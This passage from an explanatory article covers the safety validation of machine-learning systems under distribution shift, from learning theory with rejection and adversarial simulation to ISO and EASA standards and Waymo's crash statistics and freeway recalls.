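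Many weak tests together make a strong one. Standard methods for combining them change the weights of the examples, and the TDS learner might then accept the reweighted data and return a classifier that fails on the original data. Klivans and colleagues instead use the weak tests to divide the inputs into regions, and run the TDS learner again in each region. They end up with three kinds of region:

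| Region | What the PQ learner does |
|---|---|
| The TDS learner accepts | Use its classifier for this region |
| Far more common in the test distribution | Reject |
| Far more common in the training distribution | Give any label, since few test inputs fall here |

The construction is efficient in theory, since it runs in polynomial time, but it is not practical. The number of levels in the branching procedure grows with the square of the number of inputs the TDS learner uses, so the procedure would need millions of levels for a learner that uses 1,000 inputs.

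### Halfspaces and label queries

Earlier work had shown that PQ learning of halfspaces is probably intractable, and the main consequence of the equivalence is that TDS learning of halfspaces is probably intractable too. A halfspace is a linear classifier, which gives one label on each side of a flat boundary. Without a distribution shift, efficient algorithms can learn a halfspace that fits the data perfectly.

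TDS learning of halfspaces with error ε is at least as hard as ordinary learning of a region bounded by about 1/ε halfspaces. As of May 2026, no polynomial-time algorithm was known for learning even a region bounded by two halfspaces. A clear margin between the data and the boundary probably doesn't help. A general efficient algorithm would solve problems that have been open for decades, though none of this proves that such an algorithm is impossible.

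Klivans and colleagues got around the difficulty by letting the learner query the correct label of any point before it receives the test data. For a boundary through the origin, let w be the direction perpendicular to it. The learner samples random points in all directions, queries their labels (+1 or −1), multiplies each point by its label and averages the results. The average, ŵ, is close to w.

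The learner labels an input x only if ŵ·x is at least 2γ/3 away from zero, and rejects inputs closer to the boundary. If ŵ is within γ/3 of w and x has length 1, then ŵ·x and w·x differ by at most γ/3. They therefore have the same sign whenever the learner gives a label, so the label is correct. If too many training inputs lie near the boundary, the learner changes the coordinates to move some of them away and repeats the procedure on those that remain.

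This learner runs in polynomial time for any pair of distributions, and with high probability every label it gives is correct. It does not need deployment inputs, which would otherwise be the most awkward requirement for a new car or robot.

This guarantee assumes that the learner can ask for the label of any point, however far from the data. Earlier work proved that a guarantee this strong can take exponentially many queries if the points must stay within a fixed distance of the data. With images, most of the points the learner could ask about would look like random noise, and nobody could say whether they show a pedestrian. Queries seem more realistic when the features are a few physical quantities, such as speed and distance, and engineers can run an experiment for each combination.

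### Filtering out unfamiliar regions

Another way to avoid the hardness results is to make assumptions about the training distribution. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) assumes that polynomials of the features rarely take extreme values in training. This holds for bell curves and independent yes-or-no features, among others.

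Their algorithm first fits a classifier to the training data, then groups inputs by whether the classifier labels them 1 or 0. In each group, it searches for a polynomial that is small on average in training but large in deployment, and rejects the inputs where the polynomial exceeds a threshold. This filter uses a generalisation of the Chow parameter, which is the average of a classifier's output multiplied by a feature and is named after the same Chow who studied the reject option.

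The algorithm chooses each threshold so that the region it rejects is at least R times as common in deployment as in training. The rejected regions can contain at most 100% of deployment inputs, so they contain at most about 1/R of the training distribution. If R is 20, the system rejects at most about 5% of inputs from the training distribution.

A larger R means fewer of these rejections but a weaker limit on errors. When the same candidate is best in training and on both distributions together, the bound on accepted errors is roughly

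candidate's error in deployment + 2R × candidate's error in training

With R = 20, the bound is 4% for a candidate that makes no errors in deployment and errs on 0.1% of training examples. If it errs on 2% of training examples, the bound is 80%, which is too weak to be useful.

The main advance is speed. One standard test case is a rule such as "night and rain, or fog and glare", which consists of s alternatives that each require several yes-or-no features to have particular values. With d independent features, the running time falls from roughly d^√s to d^(log² s). Chandrasekaran and colleagues also give the first efficient PQ learner for rules that combine a fixed number of halfspaces, under a broad class of training distributions. Developers of a camera system would still have to show that their images satisfy the assumptions.

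### Stopping a moving machine

When a tumour classifier abstains, a pathologist looks at the slide. But a car at 45 mph travels 66 feet in the next second whether or not its software has classified the object ahead. Driving also requires a series of decisions, each of which affects what the car encounters next.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to a learner that copies an expert, such as a human driver. In the training environment, the learner sees both the situations the expert met and the actions the expert took. In the test environment, where the machine being controlled may respond differently to the same action, the learner sees only the situations. For example, dashcam videos from a new city show the road but not the steering commands.

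The learner outputs a policy, which chooses an action in each situation, and a rule for when to stop. The guarantee is that the learner rarely stops in the training environment and that, in the test environment, its expected cost before it stops is at most slightly higher than the expert's over the same period.

The algorithm, SeqRejectron, picks a policy that fits the expert's recorded actions. It also picks a set of "validators", other policies that fit those actions equally well. It follows the chosen policy until a validator would act differently, and then stops. Goel and colleagues prove that the number of validators need not grow with the length of the journey. For a 10% tolerance and 95% confidence, their construction uses at most 140. In their analysis, applying Rejectron separately at every step would multiply the data needed by the square of the number of steps, which is a factor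 of a million for a journey of 1,000 steps.

A single disagreement is hard to define for policies that choose actions at random, so the algorithm adds up the differences between the policies' action probabilities and stops when the total exceeds a budget.

Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version in five simulated environments. They trained the learner on 30 demonstrations and let the expert take over whenever the learner stopped. The table shows how much of the performance gap between the learner and the expert this closed.

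| Environment | Change in the test environment | Gap recovered | Training episodes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber (Atari game) | Harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway (Atari game) | Harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders (Atari game) | Harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

Part of the recovered performance comes from the expert. In the pendulum task, a single well-chosen validator disagreed with the learner in 96% of test episodes, so the expert probably finished most of them. The guarantee does not limit how often the learner stops in the test environment.

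Choosing the validators carefully also mattered less than one might expect from the theory. In four of the five environments, random validators did about as well as SeqRejectron. The exception was the pendulum, where random validators left 27% of the gap and SeqRejectron left 0.2% when both could stop in 5% of training episodes.

The method did poorly when the change did not lead to unfamiliar situations. It recovered only 11–14% of the gap when the walker's motors ran at 60% of normal torque or when there was wind. It recovered nothing after a single shove at the start, because the later situations resembled those in training. In one version of Space Invaders, the learner handed over control so late that the result was worse than if it had never done so.

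Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they need recordings of the expert in the test environment, which may not exist before deployment. They also assume that the expert can take over at any moment without penalty. This makes sense within the theory, because until the learner stops, it has almost always behaved as the expert would have, so the expert takes over in a situation they could have reached themselves. But if the expert is distracted, as the operator in Tempe was, nobody is in control until they react, and the guarantee does not cover what happens in the meantime.

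A machine with no expert on board needs an automatic fallback. Goel and colleagues give the example of a car trained on dry, sunny roads that pulls over in a blizzard. Pulling over still requires steering and braking on ice, so someone must design and test a controller for ice before the car is used in winter.

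## A runway detector tested in simulation: fixing the operating conditions in advance

Engineers can declare an operating domain in advance, the conditions under which a system is fit to operate, and try to show that the system is safe there. They collect data from every part of the domain and stop the system if conditions fall outside it. For a classifier, this replaces an unknown deployment distribution with a list of conditions that the developers wrote, which may be incomplete.

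Dietterich applies the process to a self-driving semi-truck on a freeway. Engineers divide the domain into scenarios, such as a car cutting in from the left, and list what could go wrong in each. Here the truck might hit something or leave the road. They set an acceptable risk, in his example one death in 100 million hours, and choose measures to achieve it, such as a minimum following distance. They use these to derive requirements for each component, including the brakes and the classifier.

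Machine learning developers usually start by gathering as much data as they can, often from sources that collected it for another purpose. Dietterich objects that such data are not guaranteed to cover the operating domain, and that the error can be arbitrarily large if most inputs in deployment come from a poorly covered region. He wants developers to collect data deliberately to cover the domain, especially its hazards, even if the resulting frequencies differ greatly from past ones. For example, if people pushing bicycles across a road make up one in 100,000 objects, a random sample of a million objects would contain about ten of them, while a developer following Dietterich's advice might stage a thousand such crossings on a test track.

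### What coverage can guarantee

Suppose the developers divide the domain into cells and measure the classifier's error rate e_c in each cell c. If q_c is the share of deployment inputs in that cell,

R_target(h) = Σ q_c e_c ≤ max e_c

whatever the shares are. For the earlier pedestrian detector, this limit is 20%, its error rate at night. If extra night images brought that down to 4%, its error would be at most 4% for any mix of day and night.

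Group DRO minimises the same worst case, but here the developers choose the groups and collect data to fill them. The approach still assumes that deployment inputs in a cell resemble the test inputs from that cell.

Measuring the error rate under every combination of conditions takes a lot of testing. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain and darkness, give 1,024 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that all of them have error rates below 1%, developers would need about 990 independent, error-free tests of each combination, or about a million tests in total.

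Dietterich also suggests checking how a network behaves between its training examples. For two neighbouring examples x₁ and x₂, developers look for the largest gap between the network's output f and a straight line:

max over α from 0 to 1 of | f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)] |

Where the gap is large, they label a new example at that point and retrain. The points must describe a scenario in terms such as speeds and positions, because a blend of two photographs rarely looks realistic. Dietterich warns that the available methods for finding the maximum may not scale to large networks.

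The check can find strange behaviour, but it compares the network's outputs with a straight line, not with the correct labels. In Ben-David and colleagues' example of interleaved points, a network that outputs 0 everywhere would pass perfectly, even if every deployment point had label 1.

### Searching for collisions

Engineers can't list every dangerous manoeuvre by hand, so some use software to search for them. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) started from recorded traffic scenes and altered the path of one nearby vehicle to make a self-driving system collide. Several of the researchers worked at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which had run the car in Tempe.

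Their program changes the vehicle's acceleration and steering within physical limits and simulates what the car's lidar would detect. It then runs the whole driving system, scores how dangerous the resulting plan is, and uses the score to choose the next change. The altered vehicle is not allowed to cross the path that the human driver took in the recording, so every scene still has a safe solution.

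The search raised the collision rate of all four systems tested. The smallest increase was from 20.4% to 25.2%, and the largest was from 14.5% to 42.2%. For a system called P3, the researchers also tried two kinds of extra training:

| Training of P3 | Collisions, recorded scenes | Collisions, altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.5% | 32.0% |
| Standard, then difficult recorded scenes | 7.0% | 21.1% |
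| With altered scenes added | 7.3% | 17.7% |

Dietterich's slides describe the rise from 8.5% to 32.0% as a 376% increase. The new rate is 3.76 times the old one, so the increase is 276%.

Training on the altered scenes clearly helped, but difficult real scenes gave about three-quarters of the same improvement. Dietterich leaves open how much additional rounds of searching and retraining would reduce the collision rate. Each round would probably need a new search, because scenes that make one system collide often don't make another collide. The scenes that made one system collide 42.2% of the time made P3 collide only 14.0% of the time.

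These are not crash rates for real driving, because Wang and colleagues chose scenes with a lot of interaction between vehicles and each system had to commit to a five-second plan after one second of lidar data. A real car keeps revising its plan. The search changes only how vehicles already in the scene move, so it could not have added fog or a person pushing a bicycle.

### 999 simulated approaches

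A search for failures does not show how often they would occur in normal use. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) combined a search with importance weighting to both find failures and estimate how often they would occur. The researchers tested a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's front camera, so that the aircraft can work out its position while landing itself. Xwing, an aviation company, funded the research, and the method was already being used to supplement the US certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

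A flight simulator generated the images. Moss and colleagues varied two inputs, the aircraft's descent angle (1 to 7 degrees) and its distance from the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). They counted it as a failure when the network missed the runway.

They also needed an operating distribution p(x), the probability of each combination x of angle and distance in real use. They assumed that angles follow a bell curve centred on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the detector is needed most often close to the runway.

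Simulating an image and running the network on it takes time, so the method builds a surrogate, a statistical model that is faster to run and predicts the result at untested points. The surrogate here is a Gaussian process, which assumes that the correlation between the results at two points falls with the distance r between them as exp(−r/ℓ), where ℓ is a constant. At each point it gives a predicted chance of failure, f(x), and an uncertainty, σ(x), which is larger far from any tested point.

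In each round, three rules choose the next points to test:

- Exploration picks the point with the highest σ(x) × p(x)^(1/ct), where t is the number of the round and c is a constant. This favours points that are both uncertain and likely in operation.
- Boundary refinement picks the point with the highest [f(x)(1 − f(x)) + 0.1σ(x)] × p(x)^(1/ct). The product f(x)(1 − f(x)) is greatest when f(x) is 0.5, on the predicted border between success and failure.
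- Failure sampling draws a random point from the region where the surrogate predicts failure, favouring conditions that are likely in operation.

As t grows, the exponent 1/ct approaches zero, so p(x)^(1/ct) approaches 1. Exploration and boundary refinement therefore start with common conditions and gradually spread to rare ones.

After 333 rounds, the researchers had tested 999 images, and the network had missed the runway in 571 of them, or 57.2%. This figure is so high because the search was looking for failures. To estimate the failure rate in operation, they applied the surrogate to a grid of 500 × 500 points and weighted each point by the operating distribution:

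p_fail ≈ Σ p(xᵢ) g(xᵢ) / Σ p(xᵢ)

Here g(xᵢ) is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure at xᵢ and 0 if it does not. The result was 0.0058.

In his slides, Dietterich contrasts the 57.2% with a failure rate of 0.6% under random sampling. Moss and colleagues calculated from their estimate of 0.0058 that 999 random images would contain about six failures, but they did not run a random test of the runway detector. The 0.6% is therefore not independent evidence for their estimate.

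The evidence that the method works comes from three artificial problems with known answers. After 999 evaluations, its estimates were within 1% of the true failure probability in all three. In the problem designed to resemble the runway detector, four simpler ways of choosing the points gave errors of 26% to 58%, and plain random sampling produced no estimate from 252,500 samples.

A smaller test with 90 evaluations compared the three rules. The error was 3.6% with all three, 4.4% with exploration alone and 94% with boundary refinement alone. Exploration seems to provide most of the accuracy, while the other rules mainly help engineers find more failures to fix.

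### What the 0.0058 depends on

The estimate is the total probability that the operating distribution gives to the failure region F:

p_fail = ∫_F p(x) dx

The network and the simulator determine F, but the researchers chose p(x). If the conditions in F are ten times as common as they assumed, the failure probability is 0.058, or about one image in 17, even though all 999 test results would be the same.

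An error that large in p(x) is easy to make. Suppose a detector fails only on approaches steeper than 4.5 degrees. If the standard deviation of approach angles is 0.5 degrees, about 0.13% of approaches are that steep. If it is 0.75 degrees, 2.3% are, or 17 times as many.

Moss and colleagues say their estimate depends largely on the assumed distribution, and they recommend learning that distribution from flight data. This seems feasible for descent angles, since pilots have flown many approaches, although an autonomous aircraft might fly them differently.

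Flight records would not help with a condition that is not one of the simulation's inputs. Suppose the sun is low behind the runway in 2% of images, and the detector misses the runway in 30% of those. The overall failure probability would be 0.98 × 0.0058 + 0.02 × 0.30, or about 0.012, which is about twice the estimate of 0.0058. A simulation that varied only angle and distance could not reveal this, however many images it generated.

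Moss and colleagues suggest adding inputs such as weather, time of day and different airports, though someone still has to think of each condition that matters, such as a low sun. Each added input also makes the search harder. A grid with 500 values for each of six inputs would have about 16 quadrillion points, so they recommend other sampling methods for larger problems.

The simulator may also depict a condition unrealistically. To check for this, Moss and colleagues propose flying some of the simulated approaches that are safe to fly and comparing the real results with the simulated ones. The dangerous approaches would remain unchecked.

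The 0.0058 is also a probability per image, not per landing. An aircraft on one approach takes many images at nearly the same angle. If the detector fails at that angle between one and two miles out, it could miss the runway for the whole mile.

### Leaving the operating domain

The declared domain is useful only if the system stays inside it. Tesla's software did not enforce this before the Williston crash.

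Some limits are easy to enforce. An aircraft can measure its descent angle without the camera, and can abandon the landing and climb if the angle goes outside the tested range. Engineers could also remove the predicted failure region from the domain. The detector would then fail less often within its domain, but the aircraft would have to abandon more landings.

Dietterich recommends putting safety margins around known hazards, using sensors to detect when the system enters those margins, and counting near misses as early signs of unknown hazards. But a car may not detect a near miss. If it must stay two metres from pedestrians and one jumps out of its way, it records only that it kept its distance. To find the near miss, the software has to calculate what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved, which requires a causal model of the situation.

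A limit on fog or low sun is harder to enforce if only the camera can detect those conditions. Conditions that are not on the list have no limit to check, so the system has to rely on a detector of unfamiliar inputs, which may miss many of them.

Dietterich therefore argues that design is never finished. He wants engineers to keep their design tools and records ready so they can quickly revise a system when a new hazard appears.

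### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

Standards for cars have a similar structure. The older one, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers systems that are dangerous without any fault, because their specification or performance is inadequate. This would include the software in Tempe. The standard also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

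The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list as follows:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3. It isn't always obvious which area a scenario belongs to. Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks, but it may not have expected the way its software handled a person with a bicycle.

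Developers first identify hazards and set acceptance criteria for how much risk may remain. They test the known hazardous scenarios and change the system where necessary. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), they must evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that they must keep monitoring the system after release, which can include checking whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate.

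The 2022 edition is still current. ISO had a working draft of a second edition in July 2026.

### Rules for AI in cars and aircraft

ISO 21448 was not written specifically for machine learning. In December 2024, ISO published a supplement on AI in mass-produced road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that the risk is not unreasonable. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) outlines the ISO/PAS 8800 process, in which developers start with a safety argument and requirements, including a definition of the possible inputs, before moving on to data and training. This is close to the order Dietterich recommends.

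*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that the older standards do not provide this translation for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. The translation is difficult because the harm from a wrong label depends on the rest of the software, as it did in Tempe.

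In European aviation, the rules are still only proposals. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and opened a three-month consultation. In June 2026 it published a proposed third issue of its technical guidance and gave the industry ten weeks to comment. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators that September, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants whether their data are representative, whether their tests include abnormal conditions and rare cases, and how they will detect changes in the data after deployment.

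In its existing guidance, EASA expects test data to cover the whole operating domain with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". These two goals conflict because a representative sample of landings would contain very few steep approaches, but a complete one needs many. Developers can satisfy both with separate test sets, or with one complete set that they reweight, as Moss and colleagues did.

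Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that the guidance does not settle how to demonstrate completeness. They propose dividing each variable into ranges, removing combinations that are physically impossible or harmless, and requiring at least one test in each remaining combination. Engineers can use the resulting list of untested combinations to plan the next tests.

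The researchers tried the method on a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Dividing the system's five variables into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 ranges gives about 55 million combinations. Their case study used a coarser division, and the method reduced the space to be tested by roughly 60%. They acknowledge that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it. A single successful test in a combination could easily miss a failure elsewhere within the same ranges.

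### How small is the unknown part?

Data can be complete only relative to a list of variables. *Challenges of Machine Learning Applied to Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* notes that "the unknown is never tested" and that a complete definition of the data assumes people can identify every varying condition when they write the requirements, which is difficult.

Critics of ISO 21448 doubt that it gives developers enough help with area 3. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but does not give the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticizes how the standard sets acceptance criteria. It also argues that the standard's approach to evaluating risk could count as a step backwards from ISO 26262, which grades each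 hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how easily they can control it.

A universal standard could hardly supply the missing probabilities, since they depend on the vehicle and where it drives. Developers would face the harder problem of obtaining these probabilities. Simulations can't provide them, because engineers choose what to simulate.

Random observations of real operation can provide some evidence. I. J. Good published a formula in 1953, which he credited to Alan Turing, for the probability that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before:

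Pr[new kind] ≈ N₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If engineers sort 10,000 randomly chosen road events into kinds and 40 kinds appear only once, the next event has about a 0.4% chance of being a new kind.

This estimates the total probability of events that nobody has listed. But it doesn't show how many of them are dangerous, and the estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide events into kinds. It also requires the next event to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so events recorded in Phoenix in summer would not give a reliable estimate for Boston in winter.

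## Waymo's driverless fleet: what miles driven can and cannot show

Once a system is in service, its developers can observe it in real use instead of in simulation. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the largest record for driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

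### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that companies with driverless cars must send to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The counts include every crash in which a Waymo hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. The figures for human drivers combine police crash records with state estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They cover only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.

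| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Over the whole distance, this comes to about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 for human drivers.

Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo's analysts raise the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The airbag comparison uses no correction and still shows a reduction of 82%, so the overall result doesn't depend on the correction.

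The analysts also adjust for where the cars drive, which is a form of importance weighting. Suppose people do 10% of their driving downtown, where they have 8 crashes per million miles, and the rest in suburbs, where they have 2. Their average is 2.6. If a robotaxi fleet does half its driving downtown, the right benchmark is 5. A fleet with 2 crashes per million miles would have a crash rate 23% below the unadjusted average but 60% below the right benchmark.

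Other differences remain. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage estimates are annual averages, so the analysts cannot weight by time of day. None of the five cities gets much snow. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it easier to beat than a benchmark of sober, attentive drivers.

The reduction varies widely by city. It is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 in every city. The 82% reduction therefore partly reflects how Waymo divides its driving among the cities.

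Outside researchers have found a similar advantage overall. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets, but a higher rate than they did in Austin. Waymo's newer figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, though they cover a different period and type of crash.

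There is strong evidence that these cars injured fewer people on these streets, and chance cannot explain the main result. Based on 182 injury crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in such crashes is about 79% to 85%. Waymo had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate, and even with so few crashes, the reduction is probably at least 85%.

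### No failures in n miles

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they need a different calculation. Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash on every mile, independently of the others. The probability of no fatal crash in n miles is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If the failure rate is p per mile, the probability of driving n miles without a failure is about e^(−pn). This probability is 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3, and at any higher p a clean record would be surprising. After n miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

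Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher.

Waymo had driven almost that far by June 2026, but one of its cars had been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo did not cause the crash, but a fair comparison has to count it because the US rate includes deaths regardless of who was at fault. With one fatal crash, the upper bound is 4.74/n instead of 3/n, which gives 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles. The fleet would need to reach 435 million miles to bring the bound below 1.09. Any further deaths would raise both figures.

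The record isn't evidence that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers either. At the US rate, a fleet would have about three deaths over this distance, too few for a reliable comparison. The US rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for a city taxi service.

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades earlier, because they often want a critical system to fail less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate this. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating it would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 4,488 cars, the number in Waymo's latest recalls, would have to run day and night for 76 years to log that many hours.

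Redundancy reduces the testing needed only if engineers can assume that the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose two teams write separate programs for the same task, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But two teams can easily overlook the same rare condition. Butler and Finelli objected that engineers would have to demonstrate the independence, and that this requires as much testing as demonstrating the low failure rate directly.

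Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking how much a clean record says about the future. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, then after n miles without a failure,

Pr[no failure in the next m miles] = n / (n + m)

After a clean run, the chance of another clean run over the same distance is only one half. After 275 million clean miles, the chance of another clean run stays above 95% for only the next 14.5 million. A more confident prediction needs other evidence, such as a design simple enough to check completely, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could be strong enough for the failure rates aircraft require.

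Dietterich's target for a self-driving truck, one death in 100 million hours, is less strict than the aircraft standard. Demonstrating that a truck meets this target would still take 300 million hours of driving without a death. At 60 mph, that is 18 billion miles, or 66 times Waymo's total.

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same while it collects miles, but Waymo regularly changes its software. Quartz (2026) puts its total at the end of March at over 220 million miles, so the fleet was adding roughly 17 million a month. If one version of the software ran for a month without a fatal crash, its record would give an upper bound of about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, 16 times the US rate. Engineers can reasonably give some credit for miles driven on earlier versions, since most of the program carries over, but they have to judge how much from the change itself because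 they can't determine it from the mileage.

A software update can also introduce a fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled software released from 20 August of that year because, in some circumstances, cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again while its lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo had issued a fix in November, but school officials in Austin counted at least five more violations after it, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

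### Estimating what the record has missed

Crash rates measure how often known kinds of failure occur. The Good–Turing formula from the previous section estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet in the record. The estimate is N₁/n, the share of observations whose kind appears only once. Suppose we pick one of the n observations at random and treat it as the last. It would have been new only if its kind appears nowhere else in the record, which has probability N₁/n. The real next observation has about the same chance of being new if it comes from the same process.

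*Unknown Examples & Machine Learning Model Generalization* (Chung, Haas and colleagues, 2018) applies this kind of estimate to training data. Suppose developers merge several overlapping databases and get 1,000 records of 400 different road scenes, 200 of which appear only once. The chance that another record would show a new scene is about 200/1,000, or 20%. If all scenes are equally common, the 400 known scenes are about 80% of the total, so there are about 400/0.8 = 500 scenes and 100 are missing. More elaborate formulas allow for unequal frequencies. Chung and colleagues also estimated what features the missing examples would have, and used these estimates to correct the training set before seeing any test data. In their experiments, this correction could produce models that generalised better.

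This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because the method assumes that the same collection process would eventually have found the missing examples. If every database covers only city streets, no pattern of repeats can reveal that freeway closures are missing. Like Good–Turing estimation, the method works only if future sampling resembles past sampling.

Even when it does, the missing events may be too numerous to find one at a time. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). A distribution has a heavy tail if very rare events together make up a large share of the total. Suppose two fleets each meet one dangerous surprise per million miles:

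| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | Once per 10 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Surprises in 270 million miles | About 270 | About 270 |
| Different kinds seen | 10 | Almost 270 |
| Surprises left after fixing every kind seen | None | 99.7% |

Both fleets start with the same failure rate. Fleet A's engineers can eliminate the failures by driving, recording them and fixing them, but the same work would leave Fleet B's failure rate almost unchanged. Koopman concludes that a fleet like B must be able to detect that it is in an unfamiliar situation and stay safe anyway, which earlier sections showed to be difficult.

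Good–Turing estimation can distinguish the two fleets. Fleet A's record contains no kind that appears only once, so N₁/n is 0, while for Fleet B it is close to 1. Waymo's recalls are too few, and too far from a random sample, for a real estimate. Between December 2025 and November 2026 they involved school buses, flooded roads, freeway closures and police hand signals, which looks something like Fleet B's record, although freeway closures came up twice.

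### The June recall

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 cases of cars entering freeway construction zones. One car did so in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April, after driving past signs that the ramps were closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo gives the cause as failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

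Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. To fix the problem, it began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed a car that might already be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and every vehicle that could drive without a human driver had the update by 29 June.

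### California's bar and the November recalls

The problem returned in the autumn. The November recall documents record eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo changed its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). On 9 November, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes, apparently in the incident on US Route 101 near Burlingame that KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* describes. The next day, a Waymo briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police cars that were holding back traffic.

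On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling their operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other markets. It reported no collisions or injuries in the incidents that preceded the ban.

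Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had apparently fixed before filing. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo still hadn't finished a remedy for that problem at the end of November, so the cars stayed off freeways.

### A known hazard with an unproven repair

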